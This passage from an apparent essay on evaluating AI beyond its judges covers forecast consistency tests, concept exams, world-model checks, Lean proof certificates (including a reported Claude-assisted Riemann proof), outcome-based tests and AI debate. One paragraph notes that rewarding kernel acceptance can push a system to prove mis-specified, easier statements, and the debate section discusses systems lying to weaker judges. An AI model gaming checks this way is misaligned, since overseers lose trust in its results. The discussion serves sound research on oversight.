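Current models pass many simple consistency checks, but the results depend on how the evaluator asks the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were very consistent about the possible outcomes of a single event. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 related questions one at a time and found frequent contradictions. In their example of related questions, a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote cannot be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%. A model can easily keep its probabilities consistent when it considers such outcomes together, so asking about them separately is a harder test and probably a more informative one.

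Yuan and colleagues also improved consistency and accuracy together by training a small language model to revise a group of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. On questions from after the model's release, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced consistency violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A contradiction seems to be most useful as a sign that some of the reasoning needs to be rechecked.

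Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on probabilities that depend on an unstated fact. Suppose a model judges from a news source's record that the source has a 70% chance of being careful. It also says that a claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 40% chance if not. Those answers commit it to

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75,$$

so its direct estimate for the claim should be 75%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the direct estimate with the calculated one.

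GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, even after Potash allowed for random differences between wordings. All seven models passed simpler checks, such as negation, almost every time, but the harder questions still showed differences, as conditional probabilities did with GPT-4.

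Potash had calculated the correct probabilities, so he could measure how well a gap predicted an error. Within each model, the rank correlation between gap and error was between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When Gemini's two estimates contradicted each other, the calculated estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct estimate had the smaller average error. Without an answer key, an evaluator would not have known which estimate to prefer. The study was small, with 90 items in the main comparison.

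### Exams written for people

A judge can also compare the different ways a system uses one concept. Exams for people rarely do this at length. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam is enough to test people only because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways.

A small example shows how much depends on that assumption. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label ten poems as haiku or not. Suppose that people only ever use three of them, the correct one and two common misunderstandings. An exam of two poems, each chosen to expose one of the misunderstandings, is then enough to identify everybody who understands. But $2^8 = 256$ of the possible labellings give the right answers for those two poems, and 255 of these are wrong about at least one other poem. A person who passes must understand, because people are assumed never to use those 255. A model might use one of them,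 so passing the exam doesn't show that it understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues add that a high score still predicts how well a model will do on more questions of the same kind. But it may not predict how well the model will use the concept in other tasks, which is usually the reason for giving the exam.

Their experiment, described earlier, asked models to define each concept and then tested three uses of it. Classification tasks asked them to judge whether examples, such as new poems and games written by economics students, fit the concept. A generation task might ask for a game in which particular players had a dominant strategy, and an editing task might ask them to complete a haiku with a section missing. After a correct definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often at generation (23%) and editing (29%), while Qwen2-VL failed 62% and 52% of those tasks. The models' error rates in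 classification were about 24% to 33%.

The published table gives higher figures for classification, with an average of 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that this inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. Doubling is a reasonable way to compare a model with chance, but the other two columns are plain failure rates, so the three are easy to misread when compared.

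The post also objects that people can know a definition without being able to apply it, even if the gap is smaller. This objection is more serious because it implies that a definition isn't a sufficient exam for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of it. They added correct classifications to the exam and found that passing the longer version predicted further success only slightly better. They also give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, in reply to the worry that people would fail the tasks too. A measured error rate for people who had given correct definitions would have been more convincing. The general argument about exams holds either way, but the size of the difference between people and models remains uncertain.

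Mancoridis and colleagues also ran two tests that need no answer key. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. In the other, the model answered an exam question correctly, wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. It also wrote some deliberately wrong answers to grade, in case it approved of everything. A contradiction means that the model was wrong either when it answered or when it graded, which is the same logic as in Fluri and colleagues' checks. Undoing the doubling gives these rates of contradiction:

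| Model | Judging its own examples | Grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, almost never disagreed with their own examples, but they contradicted themselves on a quarter to a third of the answers they graded. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the contradiction rate in the grading test as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because the test misses mistakes that a model repeats when grading. The rate may also include things that aren't misunderstandings, such as a failed attempt to write a wrong answer on purpose.

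*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a more ambiguous result from a related test of a newer model. The researchers asked models to judge definitions with an important part removed. One definition described moving pages of data out of auxiliary storage only when a program needs them, but omitted that the pages go to main storage. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it, although its own reasoning mentioned pages being loaded into main memory. The model evidently knew the concept but failed to check the text it was given. Such failures matter when a model acts as a judge, but they are weak evidence that it misunderstands the concept.

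### Whether the answers fit one world

Some concepts describe a whole system of connected facts, such as the streets of a city. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's outputs could all come from one such system. It covers systems with a finite number of situations, or states, and fixed rules for moving between them. In a taxi journey, the state is the current junction and the destination, and each turn leads to a new state.

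Checking one step at a time can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. The program doesn't track the board, but a test of single moves won't reveal this until a column fills up.

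Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two ways. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognises the continuations that are possible from only one of them. To apply the compression test, a judge needs to know only that two routes end at the same junction with the same destination. The distinction test requires the real map, so it is less useful where nobody knows the answer.

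The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes. Nearly all its turns were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test. Another model, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50 on compression and almost perfectly on distinction. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by this second model's directions and found streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. Adding random mistakes to correct directions, at the same rate as the model's own errors, produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the result.

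The poor scores mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. When they replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, only 8% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its journeys when they replaced half the turns.

Language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people. The statements "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same seating arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on the compression test, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are old, and the scores depend on how probable a continuation must be to count as accepted. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that has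 no such threshold and searches for sequences that make the model break the rules.

### Consistent and wrong

A chess program that rates every position as a draw would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks. More varied checks make such strategies harder, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues compared two methods that removed every violation from the GPT-5.1 forecasts. Adjusting the numbers mathematically improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model without special training to reconcile them made it 4.0% worse. In Potash's tests, even on questions where GPT-6.1 Sol was almost perfectly consistent, its direct estimates were wrong by the equivalent of about six percentage points near 50%.

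A system may also be consistent about a different concept from the one the evaluator has in mind. Suppose the scan-reading program from the earlier example has learned to detect only cancer that a radiologist would notice. Its verdicts don't change when someone rotates a scan or rewords the question, and they never become more favourable when a visible tumour grows. The verdicts of a program that detected all cancer would follow the same rules. To tell the two concepts apart, an evaluator needs a rule that holds for one but not the other. For example, if two scans of a patient are taken a day apart, the second with a much sharper scanner, the patient's condition is almost certainly the same in both, but a radiologist may notice the tumour only in the second. To find such a rule, the evaluator needs some idea of how the program might have misunderstood the concept.

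*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, looks for the concept a model has learned. It gives the model a small amount of new information and examines how the model extrapolates from it. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal next, not from the full position. Two different positions can have the same legal moves, so a model that groups them together may answer consistently while using the wrong concept. Another model predicted the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) recounts that Vafa and colleagues found it had not learned the gravitational forces that produce those orbits. They could tell because they already knew Newton's laws and could compare the model's extrapolations with them.

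## Proofs, certificates and observed outcomes

When no human expert can supply the answer in advance, an evaluator can sometimes ask the system for something that makes its answer easy to check.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that

$$147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Mathematicians had known for decades that the number on the left was not prime, but nobody knew its factors. Someone who tried primes in order would test more than ten million before reaching the smaller factor. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays on the search. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check his answer in a few minutes.

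The two factors are a *certificate*, extra material supplied with an answer that lets a weaker party verify it. A schoolchild's verdict on them doesn't depend on how Cole found them, how many wrong guesses he made, whether he was honest, or how much more capable he was than the child.

A certificate supports only one claim. Cole's multiplication proves that the large number isn't prime, but not that its two factors are. It is generally easiest to certify that something exists, because one can produce it. Showing that something doesn't exist, or that a rule holds in infinitely many cases, usually requires an argument. No number of successful cases can establish such a rule, but a single exception refutes it and so serves as a *witness of error*.

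### How a proof assistant works

An ordinary mathematical proof is a certificate only for readers who can follow it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was right, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts. Hales then decided to have a machine check it.

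A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. The user first states the theorem formally. Lean treats this statement as describing a type of object, and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type.

In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is therefore a program that takes such a pair and returns its two parts in the opposite order. This program is called the *proof term*. Lean checks it mechanically by confirming that it turns an input of the stated type into an output of the stated type. If the program returned the pair unchanged, the output would have the wrong type and Lean would reject it.

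Nobody writes long proofs this way. People and AI systems write in a more convenient language with shortcuts, which a large part of Lean, the elaborator, translates into proof terms. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks the finished term. Even if the elaborator is faulty or the author is dishonest, a bad proof still has to pass the kernel's check. In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) use this division between a small trusted checker and untrusted proofs to explain why Lean suits mathematics done by AI.

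A bug in the kernel would be serious, and Lean has had one. The remedy is to write more than one version of the kernel and compare their results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions exist in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The public website Lean's Kernel Arena runs these checkers on a common set of tests. When two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Comparing these checkers works much better than using a panel of language models as judges, because language models tend to share their mistakes.

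Until recently, certificates of this kind took so much work that few people could produce them. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now translate proofs into formal language themselves. Hales reports that Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. An evaluator can therefore ask a system for a formal proof along with its answer, even when the theorem is new.

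### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, takes a complex number and returns another. The distribution of the prime numbers depends on where the function equals zero. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. A zero anywhere else would refute him, but checking zeros one by one could never prove him right, because there are infinitely many.

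On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. According to HeadTopics' summary of his four-page announcement, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October and the main breakthrough came on 15 November. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

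Nobody could have judged this by reading it. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask about any proof said to have passed Lean: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

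**The statement.** Alpöge did not write the statement that he proved. It was already in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, and in ordinary notation it reads:

$$\text{for all } s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of these functions, including this statement, to Mathlib. In the same project they proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions work as intended.

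Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks Sutherland ran at MIT with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used with the official copies. They were identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition in the library.

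Lean code can compile without proving its conclusion, because the author can declare that conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland therefore listed every axiom that the five main theorems depend on. There were three, all standard in Lean, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection.

An author could also give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to some easier claim. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file that contains only the target statement and draws only on Mathlib. This statement matched the final theorem in Alpöge's code in checks by two independently written tools.

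**The kernels.** By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, on each of the 175,187 modules | All accepted |
| lean4lean, on each module | All accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, on the whole exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, another independent checker, on the whole exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
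| Lean's own kernel, on the whole exported proof | Still running |

An older version of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it couldn't handle one type of definition. Two days later, Sutherland's last run was still unfinished, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана*. However, the Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, so presumably someone else's run had finished.

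Separate kernels guard against programming errors, but all of them would be wrong if Lean's logic were unsound. The communities address this with con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. They also ran the checks on an exported file that can't execute anything, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

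Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Xataka quotes Sutherland as saying the chance that something is wrong is about zero, which seems right for the theorem as stated. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

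Producing the proof took about six weeks, and con-leche checked it in minutes. The number of failed attempts before it matters for estimating how often the system succeeds, but doesn't affect whether this theorem is true. By contrast, one brilliant diagnosis could be a lucky guess, so an evaluator should ask how many bad ones the program made.

### What the checks leave open

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anybody learning why. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That includes Alpöge, whom Mint (2026) quotes as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Rubinstein has circulated a draft exposition, but as of December no journal had published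 a complete account for human readers. International Business Times traces the length of 250,000 pages reported by several newspapers to a joke for which Alpöge apologised.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). On 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize (The Week, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann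 hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The institute isn't disputing the proof, but its rules require both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can establish only correctness. Making the argument intelligible to people is a separate task with its own methods and tests.

The proof is also weaker evidence of Claude's grasp of the mathematics than one might expect. Alpöge chose the general direction, so the achievement is not entirely Claude's, though he says Claude outpaced him towards the end. One proof, however hard, also can't show that Claude can use these ideas reliably. That would take a varied set of further problems, each with its own certificate.

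Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that, on the same day, two researchers released a 940-page proof of the hypothesis, which they had worked on for 12 years using traditional methods. Unless somebody formalises that proof, specialists will have to referee it by reading it. The referees of the Kepler proof needed four years.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

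OpenAI had made its own claim about a Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity, such as speed, becoming infinite. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model had taken about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

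Hales lists the theorem among those that now have a complete formal proof, and describes it as blow-up with forcing, which means that an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official problem description allows a suitable force in a proof that solutions break down. But a proof about forced fluids doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, and a reader who sees the headline "Navier–Stokes solved" may well have that question in mind.

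This proof has had a cooler reception. More than 8,000 people signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed the announcement without a proper write-up or due credit to earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). On 2 December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reported that researchers were not yet as confident in this proof as in the Riemann proof. The complaint about credit has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but the difference in confidence suggests that releasing Lean code is not enough by itself to convince researchers. With the Riemann proof, outsiders published answers to all of Buzzard's questions within about a day.

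On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

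Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%. This counts only the fatal errors that somebody had found in a day, so it is not an estimate of how many of the papers are wrong. The true rate among the unformalised papers will stay unknown until people or proof assistants have gone through them, and checking by people is slow. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first.

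Writing on Xena in November, Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper.

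Buzzard says nobody had yet worked through his questions for many of the other papers, although he has no reason to expect those papers to fail. In the meantime, "checked in Lean" can mean anything from a complete proof of the main result to a proof of one intermediate step.

### Whether the formal statement means what people intend

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses the idea people had in mind, because that idea exists only outside the program. Comparing the statement with the idea is the main task left for a human judge.

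Buzzard's example is a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the statement needs the condition that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are greater than 0. Lean gives no error for the faulty statement because it is well formed, even though it is false.

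Someone would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement and failed. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone's definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Then every even number $n$ is the sum of the "primes" 1 and $n - 1$, and the proof takes one line. Every kernel would accept it, because the rules of logic don't determine what "prime" means.

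Rewarding a system whenever the kernel accepts its work can push it towards statements of this kind. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, in a file that the system can't change. With Lean's Comparator, one of the two tools used on the Riemann proof, the evaluator supplies a challenge file that states the theorem without proving it, and a list of permitted axioms. The tool then checks whether the submitted solution proves that theorem using only those axioms.

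The evaluator still has to get the challenge file right. For the Riemann hypothesis this was relatively easy, because the statement takes one line and number theorists had already examined the definitions behind it. According to Hales, Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors. People have a fair chance of noticing a bad definition there, because they build on it and their proofs stop working.

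Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that more specialised subjects need. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Mathlib. Buzzard also describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully, and he says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

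That evidence has some weight, because if the definitions had left a group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof of it could pass. But this reasoning applies only to mistakes that make the claim too strong. If a definition were so loose that one entry on the list covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and only a reader who knows the groups could notice the mistake.

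In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warn against formalising everything as quickly as possible, and think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Faulty definitions could clearly do so, since later theorems would build on them. A person who checks statements also has to know the subject well enough to read them. Lean makes the gap between judge and system much smaller by replacing the question of whether a 17-million-line argument is right with the question of whether a line means what was intended, but the second question can also be hard in advanced fields.

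One can test a statement without reading every definition. One way is to prove simple facts about the new definitions, such as that 7 is prime and 9 is not, which would immediately expose the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. Another is to derive other forms of the theorem that mathematicians know to be equivalent. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland tried this with the Riemann hypothesis. These are consistency checks on the statement instead of the answer, and they have the same weakness, because a wrong definition may pass every test anyone thinks of.

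### Outcomes outside mathematics

A diagnosis comes with no formal proof to check, but an evaluator who plans ahead can test the scan-reading program by seeing whether the faint tumours later grow.

Suppose the program reports cancer in 40 scans that radiologists consider clear. A hospital follows these 40 patients for two years, along with 40 similar patients whose scans both the program and the radiologists classified as clear. The doctors who make the later diagnoses don't know which group a patient belongs to. If cancer appears in 12 patients from the first group and one from the second, the program almost certainly detected something that the radiologists missed, and the hospital can establish this even if no human judge could have seen it on the day of the scan.

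The other 28 patients may be healthy or may have slow-growing tumours, so the program's false-positive rate remains uncertain. The study also provides no information about tumours that both the program and the radiologists missed, beyond the one found in the comparison group. It took two years, and the hospital may be using a different program by then. A biopsy would be quicker, but surgeons may refuse to perform one based only on the program's output.

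Sometimes the outcome never appears, as when a court refuses bail or doctors reject a treatment. Evaluators can observe these outcomes only by acting on some of the answers they doubt, preferably chosen at random. That is acceptable for a new fertiliser on a small field, but much harder to justify for a drug that every doctor thinks is dangerous.

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, without a human judge. But a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose a system gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, while the best human forecasters give each of them 60%. About 14 of the events should happen if the system is right, and about 12 if the humans are right. Luck typically moves the total by about two in either direction, so the result won't be strong evidence for either forecast. With 100 events, the expected totals are 70 and 60, and luck typically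 moves them by only about five, so the evaluator will usually learn which forecast was closer.

The events also have to be independent. A hundred forecasts about the same election are closer to one forecast than to a hundred, because a single surprise can make all of them wrong. The method therefore works only for subjects with many unrelated questions that can be answered soon. A system that forecasts next month's events well may still forecast the next thirty years poorly, and an evaluator would need thirty years to check.

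An evaluator can avoid the wait by using discoveries that people have made but the system hasn't seen. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has done this every two years since 1994. Experimenters determine a protein's shape and keep it secret while contestants predict it from the protein's amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure of accuracy. The judges didn't need to understand how the program made its predictions or be able to predict the shapes themselves.

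The same approach can work with past discoveries, if developers train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it what scientists found afterwards. This is difficult to do cleanly, because later knowledge can leak into the training data through, for example, a modern preface to an old book. The choice of question can also give the answer away, since evaluators ask about the experiments that turned out to matter. Even a clean test can only check answers against what people know today. It can show that a system was ahead of the scientists of its cutoff date. This makes it a rehearsal like sandwiching, with past scientists as the judge and present scientists as the experts.

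### Tests made of unsolved questions

Some tests consist of questions that nobody has answered. Unlike with ordinary benchmarks, the system can't have memorised the answers, unless someone published one without the evaluator noticing, and a perfect score would mean it had done something no person has. The difficulty is marking the answers without a key.

UQ, which researchers mainly from Stanford released in 2025, consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Language models screen the proposed answers, and people examine those that pass. At release, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people had confirmed that some of these were correct. Models have improved a great deal since then. Passing the screening doesn't certify that an answer is correct. The method relies on the assumption that a model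 can recognise a wrong answer more easily than it can find a right one, and screening models that make the same mistakes as the system being tested will let those mistakes through.

FrontierMath Open Problems, from Epoch AI, includes only research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve and for which a program can check any proposed solution. The marking is therefore reliable however much more capable the AI is than its human judges. This requirement narrows the range of questions, because many important problems call for an explanation or a theory, which a short program could not test.

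OpenAI's October release was in effect another test of this type, on a much larger scale. The company gave its model thousands of questions, according to Mint, and published the results in 372 groups. If it tried 3,000 questions, for instance, and each group settled one, the success rate would be about 12%. But some of the results are only partial solutions, and nobody yet knows how many of the unformalised ones are correct, so the count of successes will keep changing as the checking continues.

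Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that doesn't solve an open problem may lack the ability, or the problem may be badly posed, or the conjecture may be false. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, and 12% on one list can't be compared with 12% on another. An unsolved question may also be easy if nobody competent has tried it. Once a solution is public, later models may have been trained on it, so the question no longer reliably tests whether they can solve it themselves. The scores are most useful for comparing systems that attempt the same list at the same time.

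### Subjects with neither a certificate nor a timely outcome

A certificate requires rules exact enough for a program or a beginner to apply, and an outcome has to arrive early enough to be useful. Engineering, chemistry, weather forecasting and much of medicine can often meet at least one of these conditions. A proof assistant can show that a computer program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the users wanted, and tests cover only the inputs tried.

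Other subjects offer very few proofs or observed outcomes. Historians can't rerun the fall of Rome to see which cause mattered most. An economist who says unemployment would have been lower under another policy is describing something that didn't happen. Advice about storing nuclear waste for ten thousand years will have an outcome, but too late to help the people who have to decide. Readings of a poem or a constitution have no outcome in the ordinary sense, and moral questions may not have one either.

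Evaluators can still check parts of such answers. An argument about economic policy contains sums, quotations, claims about the past and perhaps a prediction for next year, and a judge can confirm when any of these turns out to be wrong. A system that gets them wrong deserves less trust on the rest. But correct parts don't guarantee a correct conclusion, because somebody still has to decide how much weight each deserves and whether the argument leaves out a consideration that would change the answer.

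## Debate and criticism before a weaker judge

When an AI system makes an argument about economic policy, the judge may not know what the argument leaves out. A second system might know, and it will have a reason to point out the omission if its reward depends on beating the first. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training systems this way. Two systems defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a judge decides which one to believe. Whatever reward one system gains, the other loses. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

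A judge who can't follow the whole subject may still be able to decide a small part of it, so the debaters have to narrow their disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a large program. One system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code, saying that the library doesn't behave as the writer claims. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. A person can quickly look up the version and rule on the debate without having read the rest of the change.

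The version number settles the debate only because both sides have made their cases depend on it. The judge learns nothing about the rest of the code. If the reviewer had criticized a correct function and missed a faulty one, the author would have won the debate even though the program was faulty.

### What debate can settle in principle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the advantage of debate in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They assume a judge whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the judge checks an argument from a single system, it can settle any problem in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. Cole's factorisation was a proof of this kind. If two systems debate and both play as well as possible, the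 same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

A board game shows how debate extends what a judge can check. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a game that lasts 40 moves, 20 by each player. A written proof that White can would have to include White's reply to everything Black might do. If Black always has ten options, that makes $10^{20}$ lines of play, far more than anyone could read. In a debate, the system that answers "yes" plays White, the one that answers "no" plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the answer is yes.

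The same method works for long calculations. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. The first system writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the second system says which. They repeat this with the disputed half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. The memory contents have to be short enough to write down each round, which is why the theoretical result applies to problems that need limited memory.

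The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, and it doesn't show that training will produce such play. To choose the correct half, the second system has to know the true contents of the memory at the halfway point, so it must have done the calculation itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei put no limit on how much computing the debaters can do, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider too strong an assumption.

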